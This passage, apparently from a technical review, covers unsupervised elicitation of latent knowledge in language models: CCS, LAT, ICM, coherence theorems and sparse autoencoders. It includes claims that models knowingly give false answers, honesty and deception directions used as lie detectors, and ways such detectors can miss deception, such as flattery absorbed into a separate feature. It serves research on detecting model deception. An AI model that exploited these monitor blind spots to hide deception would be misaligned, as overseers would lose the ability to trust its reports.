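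The simple method does contain some of the same logic. Let *a* and *b* be the readings of the "Yes" and "No" versions along some direction. Then

Var(*a* − *b*) = Var(*a*) + Var(*b*) − 2Cov(*a*, *b*)

The first two terms are large when the readings are far from zero, much like the confidence term. The last adds to the total when the readings are opposite, much like the consistency term. If truth gives readings of 1 and −1, always opposite within a pair, the variance of the difference is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The topic of the question gives the same reading in both versions, so the variance of its difference is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Whoever writes the two opposite answers has therefore already removed most of the features that could compete with truth.

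Schouten and Bloem found that the consistency term of the loss, which expresses the law of negation, mattered less than the confidence term. They tested both terms on five datasets where CCS worked well, using a version of the confidence term that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike. Accuracy was between 87% and 100% with the full loss, between 81% and 100% without the consistency term, and between 60% and 70% without the confidence term.

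They argue that probabilities can only get close to 0 or 1 if the activations lie far out along the probe's direction, so the confidence term favors directions with high variance. Truth is often one of these directions in contrast pairs. Without the confidence term, a direction along which activations hardly vary could satisfy the consistency term, because both probabilities would stay near 0.5. Schouten and Bloem propose looking for directions along which the two activations in a pair cancel out *relative to* how much activations vary along them overall.

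They also found cases where the first principal component isn't enough. When they read the activations at the final period instead of the answer word, it scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%. The truth direction was the second or fourth component instead of the first. So a better objective can help when something other than truth varies more between the two versions.

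### Reading a concept that the prompt names

*Representation Engineering* similarly uses principal components but does not rely on the logic of negation. Its reading method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), puts each text into a template about a concept, such as "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", and records the activation at the end. It then pairs the texts, often at random, and takes the top principal component of the differences between their activations. Between 5 and 128 texts are usually enough. Since neither text in a pair has to be the negation of the other, the procedure also works for concepts such as risk, morality and happiness.

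On six of the datasets that Burns and colleagues used, LAT averaged 82% with DeBERTa, compared with 69% for CCS. The comparison was uncontrolled, because the CCS figures came from the earlier paper and LAT used its own prompts, which asked about a concept chosen for each dataset, such as "plausible reasoning" for one and "entailment" for another.

*Representation Engineering* also tested LAT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest Llama 2 chat model chose the right answer 29.9% of the time under the usual scoring, which picks the answer the model gives the highest probability. LAT raised this to between 65.9% and 69.8%, which the paper takes as evidence that the model knowingly gives false answers. But prompting the model to rate each answer's truthfulness already gave 59.2%, which means much of the improvement came from asking about truthfulness directly.

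In an experiment on how pleasant different situations are, leaving out the template greatly reduced accuracy, so the prompt partly served the purpose that negation serves in CCS. The experiment also gave a reason to take label-free directions seriously. A probe trained with labels by logistic regression predicted pleasantness best, but strengthening or suppressing its direction barely changed what the model wrote. The principal component, which is found without labels, did affect the model's writing. The best direction overall, however, was the difference between the average activations of pleasant and unpleasant situations, which requires labels.

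To find honesty rather than truthfulness, the researchers gave the model true statements and told it to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person. The resulting direction distinguished the two instructions in new examples with over 90% accuracy. No one labeled the statements, but writing "honest" in one prompt and "dishonest" in the other in effect labeled the pair. When the researchers used the direction as a lie detector, it also responded to passages where the model was only considering what would happen if it lied, so it may represent the subject of dishonesty as well as the act.

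### Information that enters without being called a label

Burns and colleagues used the correct labels to construct some of their questions. They disclose this, but it is easy to overlook because of the words "without supervision". One of their datasets sorts news articles into four topics and another sorts texts into 14. To turn these into questions with two options, they paired the correct topic with a random wrong one, which guaranteed that exactly one option was right. A yes-or-no question can be written without knowing the answer, since either yes or no must be right.

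Two answers can also differ in more than truth. In COPA, for example, one must choose whether a host serving dinner is more likely to leave the guests hungry or gracious. Schouten and Bloem found that the strongest contrastive direction tracked whether an option was pleasant or unpleasant, and using it to pick the right option was hardly better than guessing. The second-strongest direction reached 70% accuracy. Someone without labels could have seen that two directions stood out, but would have had to inspect examples to learn what each one meant.

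Some of the models had learned from labels too. The researchers trained RoBERTa and DeBERTa on labeled examples of whether one sentence implies another, because these models can't easily answer questions otherwise. UnifiedQA's developers had trained it on questions with answers. CCS doesn't always need a model trained this way. On Amazon reviews, it reached 93.7% accuracy using a version of DeBERTa without this training, in a setup where the model's own outputs reached only 71.6%.

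Prompts are another source of information. The experiment showing that CCS can work with very few pairs, sometimes only one, used the prompt with the best zero-shot accuracy on each dataset. Identifying that prompt required correct answers.

Labels also fixed the orientation. Reporting the better of the two orientations, as Burns and colleagues did, would by itself raise a useless probe's expected accuracy from 50% to about 52% on a test set of 400 questions. *Representation Engineering* used labels to choose both the orientation and the layer. An orientation fixed once, on questions with known answers, may not stay correct. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that CCS probes that did better than chance without any preceding text usually did worse than chance on questions related to a long conversation. The probes were also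 sometimes unreliable on general factual questions in that setting.

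## The view that pretraining has already picked out the concept

The prompts in *Representation Engineering* could use the word "truthfulness" only because the models already connected it with something. On a third view, this is the main reason label-free methods work at all. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, and that text includes countless passages in which people check sums, correct errors and rate advice. Predicting such passages well requires a grasp of correctness, truth and helpfulness. Researchers therefore only have to get the model to apply these concepts, which Wen and colleagues call elicitation, and don't have to teach them or recognize them by their logic.

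Training a model only to predict text could give it a concept of truth if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will then predict what comes next more accurately. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer network on data of this kind. It memorized individual facts within a few steps and only much later began to separate true from false statements along a linear direction. They found supporting evidence in real language models, but present this mechanism as only one way a truth direction can arise.

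### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

Wen and colleagues turned the idea into an algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It gives provisional labels to a set of examples and revises them until the model can easily predict each label from all the others. To test one label, the algorithm puts the other examples and their labels into the prompt, adds the example in question, and reads off the probability that the model gives to its label. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the mutual predictability of the dataset *D*:

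*P*(*D*) = Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all other examples with their labels)

Here *x*ᵢ is an example and *y*ᵢ its label. The hope is that labels will predict one another well only if they all follow a single concept that the model has. But they would also do so if they were all the same, so the full score subtracts *I*(*D*), a count of logical contradictions:

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

The researchers usually set α, the weight of the first term, to 50 and sometimes lowered it to 20 or 30 to speed up the search.

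This example uses the four claims 5 + 7 = 12, 5 + 7 = 13, 8 + 6 = 14 and 8 + 6 = 15. The probabilities in the third column of this table are made up but plausible.

| Labels, in order | Basis | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, false, true, false | Correctness | 0.9 | 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42 | 0 | −21 |
| true, false, false, true | Arbitrary | 0.5 | 4 ln 0.5 = −2.77 | 0 | −139 |
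| true, true, true, true | All the same | 0.95 | 4 ln 0.95 = −0.21 | 4 | −14 |

The first two labelings both respect the rule that a sum can't have two different answers, so logical consistency doesn't distinguish them, but mutual predictability does. If we hide the last label in the first row, the other three are all correct, and the model can infer from them that 8 + 6 = 15 should be "false". If we hide the last label in the second row, two of the remaining labels are correct and one is wrong, and we assume the model can then only guess.

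The third labeling scores best, even though it contains two contradictory pairs (the formula counts each pair in both orders, giving 4). Wen and colleagues also found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their algorithm repairs them directly. It takes two conflicting claims, tries every consistent way of labeling them, and keeps the one with the highest score. Labeling all four claims false would break no rule, so the search has to rely on the model's predictions to avoid that labeling.

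Unlike CCS, ICM can distinguish correct labels from the same labels with "true" and "false" swapped. Its labels are English words, and a model trained on a lot of English is more likely to label 8 + 6 = 14 "true" than "false", so the prompt's wording both names the concept and determines which side of it gets which label.

A dataset with thousands of examples has too many possible labelings to try them all, so ICM starts with a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions and recomputes the score. It always accepts a change that raises the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score with probability exp(Δ/*T*), where Δ is the change in score, which is negative, and *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search. ICM usually corrects early mistakes later. Even when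 the researchers made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately.

### Results

Wen and colleagues used the labels that ICM produced to train Llama 3.1 base models further, or as examples in the models' prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model judged whether a worked solution was correct. On TruthfulQA, it judged whether a proposed answer was correct, and on Alpaca, which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless. The training sets for these three tasks contained between 2,048 and 2,560 examples. In a fourth task, the model judged which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. For comparison, the researchers also used golden labels, which are a benchmark's own correct answers, and labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model.

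| Task | ICM labels | Golden or human labels | GPT-4o labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% (golden) | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% (golden) | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | 65.5% (human) | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% (golden) | 77.0% | – |

With no training and no examples in the prompt, the base models scored only about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. The researchers were suspicious of results so close to those from training on the correct answers, so they reran the experiments on copies of the data without labels. One researcher also replicated the findings with separate code on a different model. CCS did much worse, even though the researchers used the correct answers to pick its best layer and orientation.

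The Alpaca result is less impressive than it looks, because each human training label came from one person, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. So ICM beat noisy human labels, not the best ones people could provide.

The gender task comes closest to the case that motivates this research, in which a model can judge something that people can't. The researchers estimated human accuracy at 60%, using five annotators and 100 test pairs, while ICM reached about 80%. They could measure accuracy only because the bloggers had reported their own gender.

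In another experiment, the researchers randomly corrupted golden labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Llama did substantially worse with the corrupted labels than with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes follow from how the model understands the concept, which supports the view that the concept was already there. It also means that ICM will consistently reproduce errors in the model's concept, and these are harder to notice than random errors.

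Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used a variant of ICM to label claims about 5,000 pairs of outputs, each of the form "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". They trained a reward model, which scores answers, on these labels, and then trained the assistant to score highly on it. They trained a second assistant using a reward model trained on high-quality human labels. Another reward model, based on Claude 4 Opus, gave the two assistants about equal scores on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety but worse on math and code.

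The results for the reward models are less favorable to ICM. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, ICM slightly outperformed 5,000 human labels, and *Unsupervised Elicitation*, an earlier summary by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports that a Haiku-based assistant beat its human-supervised counterpart. With Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 human labels produced a better reward model on average than ICM did. On two difficult test sets, where most of the reward models were close to guessing, the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. In this comparison, the stronger model improved the results from good human labels more than those from ICM, although one might have expected the advantage of elicitation to grow with the model's abilities.

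ICM fails when the model has not learned to connect the task with the concept, as in the test with the sun poems, but it works well for many moral judgments. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to four base models. On 2,024 everyday judgments, such as whether quitting a job without notice is polite, its labels were at least 81% accurate for every model. On a second benchmark, the accuracy of Mistral-7B rose from 67% to 96% for commonsense morality, but only from 49% to 60% for judging which of two situations was more pleasant. The labels on the everyday judgments record what survey participants thought, so the first result shows that ICM can recover popular opinion. That is useful for studying morality, but popular opinion is also one of the things a search for truth is most likely to find by mistake.

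### Pretraining as hidden supervision

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to all of them together. One can compute it by asking the questions one at a time, showing the model its earlier answers each time:

χ = log₂ *p*(*a*₁) + log₂ *p*(*a*₂ | *a*₁) + log₂ *p*(*a*₃ | *a*₁, *a*₂) + …

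The order of the questions makes no difference if the model's predictions obey the laws of probability. The predictions of real language models obey them only approximately.

In their example, someone chooses a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. The probability of choosing mayonnaise for both is 0.3. Otherwise, the person chooses mustard or another sauce for the burger and ketchup or another sauce for the fries, and each of these four combinations has a probability of 0.175. If we consider only the burger, mustard (0.35) is more likely than mayonnaise (0.3). But the most coherent pair of answers is mayonnaise on both.

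Coherence can also be expressed as description length. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a message with probability *p*, so mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits and any of the alternatives takes 2.51. Maximizing coherence therefore means seeking the answers with the shortest description, which is a version of Occam's razor in which the pretrained model's probabilities define simplicity.

ICM's mutual predictability differs slightly from coherence because it measures how well each answer can be predicted from all the others, including later ones. Answers that support each other can therefore score well even if they are improbable as a whole. If we lower the probability of mayonnaise on both to 0.01 and divide the rest equally among the four alternatives, the coherence of the mayonnaise pair falls to −6.6, far below the −2.0 of each alternative. But each mayonnaise answer still predicts the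 other with certainty, so the pair's mutual predictability remains perfect. Qiu and colleagues expect the two measures to agree closely when there are many questions and a few answers are enough to predict the rest.

Their main result, Theorem 5.5, is about learning from *N* labeled examples with a preference for short descriptions. The learner looks for answers that fit the labels, but pays a penalty for answers with a long description under a chosen prior, which is an assignment of probabilities to all possible sets of answers. The theorem gives a lower bound on accuracy that holds with probability 1 − δ. For very small δ, the part of the bound that depends on the prior *P* is approximately

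−√(2 / (*N* log₂(1/δ))) · KL(*Q*‖*P*)

where *Q* is the distribution that the correct answers come from, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly *P* approximates it. So the best prior, as far as this bound is concerned, is the one closest to *Q*. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available, because it has learned from the largest sample of data.

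The theorem gives a weak guarantee. It requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the number of bits needed to describe the answers. Suppose there are 1,000 questions and the prior gives every correct answer a probability of 0.9 independently, so the full set takes 152 bits. If "much larger" means ten times, log₂(1/δ) is 1,520. Another term in the bound, −√(2 log₂(1/δ)/*N*), then keeps the whole bound below zero until *N*, the number of labels, exceeds 3,040. Qiu and colleagues point out that the method with the best lower bound needn't be the best in typical cases. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that maximize coherence without any labels. They conjecture that these methods are equivalent to the ones it covers under certain conditions, but they give only a heuristic argument.

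They argue that the supervision is already in the pretrained model. The search for coherent answers is unsupervised, but the overall method, including pretraining, is semi-supervised. This makes ICM's success compatible with the impossibility theorems, because pretraining supplies the assumptions that unlabeled data lack. In the mechanism that Ravfogel and colleagues describe, the supervision comes from which statements people write next to each other, and nobody labels any statement as true.

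According to Qiu and colleagues, the pretrained model also has to be good enough that the full set of true answers is more coherent than an average set of answers drawn from it. Otherwise the search may settle on answers that are coherent but false. The true answer needn't be the model's most likely answer to every question. The researchers argue that pretraining makes most sets of coherent, false answers improbable, but they leave open whether only one candidate set remains.

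Their experiments gave mixed results. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters gave higher probabilities to deliberately deceptive math solutions by GPT-5 than to honest ones. But when they measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. In another experiment, which they describe as lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly revised its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions in light of its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis included the phrase "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The answers became more coherent by converging on a persona, which is unrelated to whether they were true.

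Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025), in *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, prove a different kind of guarantee, which needs no labels. They call a model coherent if it responds the same way to equivalent prompts, such as the active and passive versions of a sentence. Their method replaces a model with the closest coherent one. If the ideal model is itself coherent and belongs to the class of models under consideration, this replacement never increases the average distance to the ideal model.

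Suppose the ideal probability of "yes" is 0.9 for both versions of a question, and the model gives 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. With squared distance and equal weights, the closest coherent model gives 0.7 for both, and the average squared error falls from 0.08 to 0.04. But if the model gave 0.1 for both versions, it would already be coherent, and the method would leave it unchanged. So the theorem guarantees that the model won't get worse on average, but not that its answers will be accurate. The method also requires someone to know which questions are equivalent.

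### How much of the algorithm is necessary

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could match ICM on the same datasets. They compared a base model's accuracy without examples to its accuracy with many correctly labeled examples in the prompt, and measured how much of the gap each method closed. If the two accuracies were 50% and 70%, a method that reached 66% would close 80% of the gap.

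Examples with random labels closed between 53% and 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single randomly labeled example brought accuracy to within one point of what correctly labeled examples achieved. Such an example carries no information about which answers are right, but it does show the model the kind of question and the form the answer should take. The models' low initial scores were therefore due more to an unclear task than to a lack of knowledge. This also weakens one of Wen and colleagues' arguments, that near-chance scores without examples show the models hadn't simply memorized the benchmarks.

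Random labels weren't always enough. On GSM8K, they brought accuracy to about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels. Bootstrapping, which uses the model's predictions from one round as the examples for the next, helped close the remaining gap. Combined with a rule that removes contradictions, it closed 83% to 100% of the gap. When the researchers trained the models on the labels instead of putting them in the prompt, this combination closed 91% to 99%.

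None of these simpler methods directly maximizes mutual predictability, although bootstrapping may increase it indirectly. In an online discussion of the paper by Wen and colleagues, a researcher who mentored the follow-up wrote that he had become more skeptical that mutual predictability was essential. Another researcher, who was replicating Wen and colleagues' work, attributed much of the success to the consistency rules and to words such as "truthfulness" in the prompts. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that a probe inspired by mutual predictability did about as well as CCS. They attribute this to both methods favoring directions that separate the examples by a wide margin. Schouten and Bloem had made a similar argument about the confidence term in CCS.

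On TruthfulQA, some of the supervision was less hidden, because the consistency rule in the original experiments used the golden labels, as Shrivastava and colleagues report. The rule required two answers to the same question to get the same label if their correct labels matched, and opposite labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. The rule requires these four to get the same label, so a model that can reject Rome also gets the other three right. The 90.9% was therefore not achieved entirely without labels, though the rule doesn't explain the whole result, since Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on TruthfulQA was only moderately worse without it.

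Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, even though Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to about 60%. Stopping at the peak would require measuring accuracy against the correct labels. ICM is also slow, because every new label requires re-evaluating the existing ones, so the computation grows with the square of the number of examples. Labeling 256 examples took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping in their later tests partly because it was faster.

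### Evoking a concept and teaching one

The ablations weaken the case for ICM as an algorithm, but they strengthen the case that the model had already learned the concepts in pretraining. If a model can judge helpfulness almost as well after one randomly labeled example as after many correct ones, it can't have learned much from the labels. Matching golden labels on these benchmarks is therefore easy, and is only weak evidence that a method could find a concept that is harder to evoke.

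Golden labels also raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points when the training set grew from 2,000 examples to about 30,000. The label-free methods mostly didn't improve with the larger set, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. Shrivastava and colleagues, who didn't test ICM at this size, argue that large amounts of correct data teach the model something new, whereas elicitation can only draw on what the model has already learned.

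Experiments that reward a model for agreeing with itself show a similar limit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared training on correct answers with training that rewarded agreement with the majority of the model's own answers. The two did equally well at first, but under the majority reward, accuracy later fell while the reward kept rising. The paper concludes that such training amplifies the model's initial preferences, which helps only as long as the answers it is confident in tend to be correct.

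The datasets in the January 2026 study also favored elicitation. They had roughly equal numbers of true and false examples, every question had an objective answer, and no other feature stood out more than the correct one. Canavan and colleagues later relaxed these idealized conditions. The gender task was also favorable because people were bad at it but didn't share a well-known wrong theory that the model could have learned instead. Shrivastava and colleagues see no strong reason to expect their simple techniques to elicit superhuman knowledge from very powerful models, since on real questions a false belief may be just as consistent as the truth and more prominent in what people write.

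## The view that linear and sparse structure is enough

Methods based on logic or prompts require some idea of the target concept. A fourth view holds that researchers may be able to find concepts without one, using the geometry of a model's activations. On this view, training produces activations in which concepts lie along straight lines and each text involves only a few concepts. Locatello and colleagues' theorem allows any smooth function to mix the underlying factors, but linearity leaves far fewer possible mixtures, and sparsity can then identify the right one. If this works, researchers could find thousands of concepts at once, including some that nobody thought to look for.

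### What a model's outputs reveal about its activations

A language model turns its last activation into predictions in a simple way. It has a vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y*. The probability that *y* comes next after a text *x* is proportional to exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)), where *f*(*x*) is the activation just before the output. If we compare *y* with some fixed token *y*₀, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

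log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*₀ | *x*)] = *f*(*x*)·[*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)]

This is a linear equation for *f*(*x*). If the activation consists of *d* numbers, then *d* such equations determine it, as long as none follows from the others. Suppose another model gives every token the same probability as the first model does after every text. Its log ratios are then the same too, and they depend linearly on its own activation *f*′(*x*). So *f*(*x*) is a linear function of *f*′(*x*), meaning *f*(*x*) = *Mf*′(*x*) for some matrix *M*.

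*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) adapts this result from a 2021 paper by Roeder and colleagues. The result requires both models to have the same vocabulary and the same *d*. It also requires diversity, meaning that the activations and the differences between token vectors each vary in all *d* dimensions. The matrix *M* then has an inverse, so the two models' activations contain the same information.

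Marconato and colleagues also prove a more general theorem that needs neither equal *d* nor diversity. Without those assumptions, the linear relation holds only for the part of the activation that affects the output, and the rest can differ arbitrarily. This limits what we can learn from the theorem about latent knowledge, because if a model's last activation contained a belief that didn't affect any next-token probability, an equivalent model might not have it.

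Real models satisfy the assumptions only approximately. Two models would have identical outputs if both perfectly reproduced the distribution of their training text, but the size of the activation limits how closely they can match it. The formula also gives every possible text a probability above zero, even sequences that never occur.

Even when the result holds exactly, it doesn't single out any concept. Suppose model A's activations are pairs of numbers (*t*, *p*), where *t* represents truth and *p* represents politeness. For the same input, model B's activations are (2*t* + *p*, *t* + *p*), but its token vectors compensate for the change, so both models make the same predictions.

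| Sentence | Model A | Model B | First minus second number in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| true, polite | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | 1 |
| true, rude | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| false, polite | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| false, rude | (−1, −1) | (−3, −2) | −1 |

A linear probe can read truth from either model, using the first number in model A and the difference between the numbers in model B. But neither number in model B tracks truth by itself, and the models' outputs give no reason to prefer A's axes to B's. The angle between truth and politeness also differs. They vary at right angles in model A, but along (2, 1) and (1, 1) in model B, only 18 degrees apart. Methods based on principal components can also go wrong, because the direction of greatest variance in model B is a mixture of truth and politeness.

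Marconato and colleagues consider linear probes that predict how a model would answer a question added to the end of a text, such as "Is the text written in English?" Under the diversity condition, if such a probe can read the answer from the text's own activation in one model, then a probe can do so in every model with the same outputs. The same would apply to a question about whether the text is honest. Linear readability is therefore more than an accident of one training run. But these probes predict the model's answer, which we can't trust when the model may be lying.

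### How human concepts enter the picture

So far the argument has only compared models with each other. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, relate activations to human concepts by assuming that text comes from hidden concepts, each with a limited number of possible values. They show that, under certain conditions,

*f*(*x*) ≈ *A* · [log *p*(*c* = *c*ᵢ | *x*)]ᵢ + *b*

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are all the possible combinations of concept values. The activation is then a linear mixture of the log probabilities of these combinations, given the text. Besides diversity, this requires the text to determine the concepts almost completely. It also requires that seeing one token rather than another doesn't change the probabilities of the concepts much.

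The formula implies that if two texts differ only in one yes-or-no concept, their activations differ along a direction that depends only on that concept. This would explain why subtracting a model's activation for "woman" from that for "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king". It would also explain why linear probes work.

Recovering the concepts from the mixture is much harder. Even 20 yes-or-no concepts have 1,048,576 possible combinations, far more than the number of entries in an activation, so *A* has no inverse.

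Liu and colleagues tested the theory on 27 concepts in Llama 2 and Pythia models, using pairs of texts that differ in one concept. For each concept, they computed the direction of the differences and also trained a classifier with labels. Each classifier lined up closely with its own concept's direction and much less with the others. The close match isn't surprising, because the direction and the classifier came from the same pairs. The low overlap between concepts is better evidence that the models represent them separately.

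These theorems cover only the last layer, but people often look for honesty in the middle layers. The result above for earlier layers only compares models with each other, so the evidence that those layers represent concepts linearly is empirical.

### How sparsity makes directions visible

Separating a linear mixture into its features requires an assumption beyond linearity. Dictionary learning uses sparsity, the assumption that each activation is a sum of only a few features from a large dictionary, *x* ≈ *Dz*. The columns of *D* are the features' directions, and *z* lists how strongly each feature is active, with most entries zero. The task is to find both *D* and *z* from the activations alone.

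A sparse autoencoder does this with a small network. Its encoder computes *z* from *x*, and its decoder multiplies *z* by *D* to rebuild *x*. Researchers train both to reconstruct *x* as accurately as possible while keeping *z* sparse. The popular TopK version keeps only the *k* largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The dictionary can have more entries than the activation has numbers, which basic ICA doesn't allow. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used 4,096 entries for activations of 768 numbers, with 40 entries active at a time.

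To see why sparsity helps, suppose a deception feature lies along (2, 1) and a politeness feature along (1, 1). Each feature is either absent or present with positive strength, and no text contains both.

| Deception | Politeness | Activation | Entries needed with directions (2, 1) and (1, 1) | Entries needed with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (2, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | (6, 3) | 1 | 2 |
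| 0 | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | (2, 2) | 1 | 2 |

All the points lie on two rays from the origin, which are the features' true directions. A dictionary with these two directions needs only one entry per text, while a dictionary with the ordinary axes needs two. An autoencoder limited to one entry at a time therefore has to find the true directions to rebuild the activations, and it needs no labels to do this. A linear map, like the one from model A to model B, moves the rays but leaves them visible.

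If deception and politeness always occur together and with equal strength, the activations are (3, 2), (6, 4), (9, 6) and so on, all on a single ray. The best dictionary then has one entry along (3, 2), meaning something like "polite deception", and more texts of the same kind won't separate the two concepts.

When there are more features than numbers in an activation, the same activation can also have more than one sparse explanation. If we add a third feature along (0, 1) and texts can contain two features at once, the activation (3, 2) could be one unit each of deception and politeness, since (2, 1) + (1, 1) = (3, 2). It could also be 1.5 units of deception and half a unit of the new feature, since (3, 1.5) + (0, 0.5) = (3, 2). Both explanations use two features, so even someone who knows the whole dictionary can't tell from the activation whether the text is polite.

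### When recovery is guaranteed

Mathematicians have proved that dictionary learning finds the right features if conditions like these hold:

- Each activation contains only a few features.
- The directions overlap so little that two different sparse combinations never produce the same activation.
- Features occur in varied combinations, and no two always occur together.
- There is enough data, and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly.
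- The encoder is powerful enough to find the right combination for each activation.

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts an older theorem of this type to sparse autoencoders. If two dictionaries with *n* entries both meet the overlap condition and reconstruct the data exactly with *k* active entries, they differ at most in the order and scale of their entries. The theorem requires *k* · C(*n*, *k*)² suitably chosen examples, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries out of *n*.

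For a simulation with 16 features, three of them active at a time, the theorem requires 940,800 examples. Song and colleagues used only 50,000, and a TopK autoencoder still found directions with an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. With 4,096 entries, 40 of them active, the theorem would require a number of examples with 195 digits. The theorem therefore can't by itself guarantee success on a language model, although the simulation suggests that far less data can be enough.

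The overlap condition is also hard to meet. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves that sparse combinations are unique if no two directions have an overlap (the cosine of the angle between them) of 1/(2*K* − 1) or more, where *K* is the number of active features. For 40 active features, the limit is 0.013. A geometric result called the Welch bound implies that among 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least 0.032, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition with more than 15 active features. The condition is stricter than necessary, because it guarantees uniqueness for every possible combination of features, including those that never occur.

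Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur. They prove that two autoencoders that pass this weaker test and reconstruct the data well have nearly the same dictionaries and codes, apart from order and sign, provided that features occur in sufficiently varied combinations and strengths. They also prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different entries. Two lie detectors could therefore share a "deception" direction but flag different texts as deceptive.

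The requirement that features seldom occur together may be the hardest for real concepts to meet. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) developed a training algorithm that adjusts each entry's threshold until it is active at a chosen rate. They proved that a simplified version recovers every feature if the features' directions are random and several other conditions hold. One of these conditions is that, for any two features, the share of texts containing the first that also contain the second is well below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the total number of features.

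With 256 features, 1/√*n* is about 6%, and recovery in the simulations dropped sharply as the share approached this level. With a million features, 1/√*n* would be 0.1%. Deception's share would almost certainly be higher than that, since many deceptive texts are also attempts to persuade.

### Shrinking, vanishing and absorption

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive an optimal solution for a simplified autoencoder. They find that it generally recovers the true features completely only if they are so sparse that almost no activation contains more than one.

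In one example, a two-dimensional activation represents three features. Their directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two nearly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder gives strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which understates the strongest feature and misses the third. The error is only partly due to the autoencoder, because no method could determine from the activation alone whether 0.2 is 1.0 − 0.8 or 0.2 − 0.

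Their remedy gives less weight to reconstruction errors in dimensions that many features share. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised the average interpretability score from 76% to 80%. This score measures how well one language model can predict when an entry will be active from another model's description of it. Random structure can also score highly, so the increase is weak evidence of recovery.

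Concepts that contain other concepts cause a different problem. Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary never contains an entry that is active only when another entry is active, unless the two have the same direction. The proof applies to autoencoders trained with a penalty on the total strength of their active entries. Every labrador is a dog, so an optimal dictionary can't have one entry for all dogs and another, with a different direction, for labradors.

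Suppose a model represents a labrador as one unit of "dog" plus one unit of "labrador" at right angles to it. Two separate dictionary entries would need a total strength of 2 to reproduce this activation. A single entry pointing halfway between them needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty favors it. The dictionary therefore gets a "labrador" entry that already includes being a dog, and its "dog" entry is active only for other breeds. Researchers call this absorption. In a known example, an entry for words starting with S was not active for the word "short", which had its own entry.

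Absorption could be dangerous in a lie detector. If flattery had its own entry, the general deception entry might be inactive whenever the deception was flattery. Someone who checked the texts that activate the general entry would see only real deception and would have no reason to suspect that the entry misses flattery.

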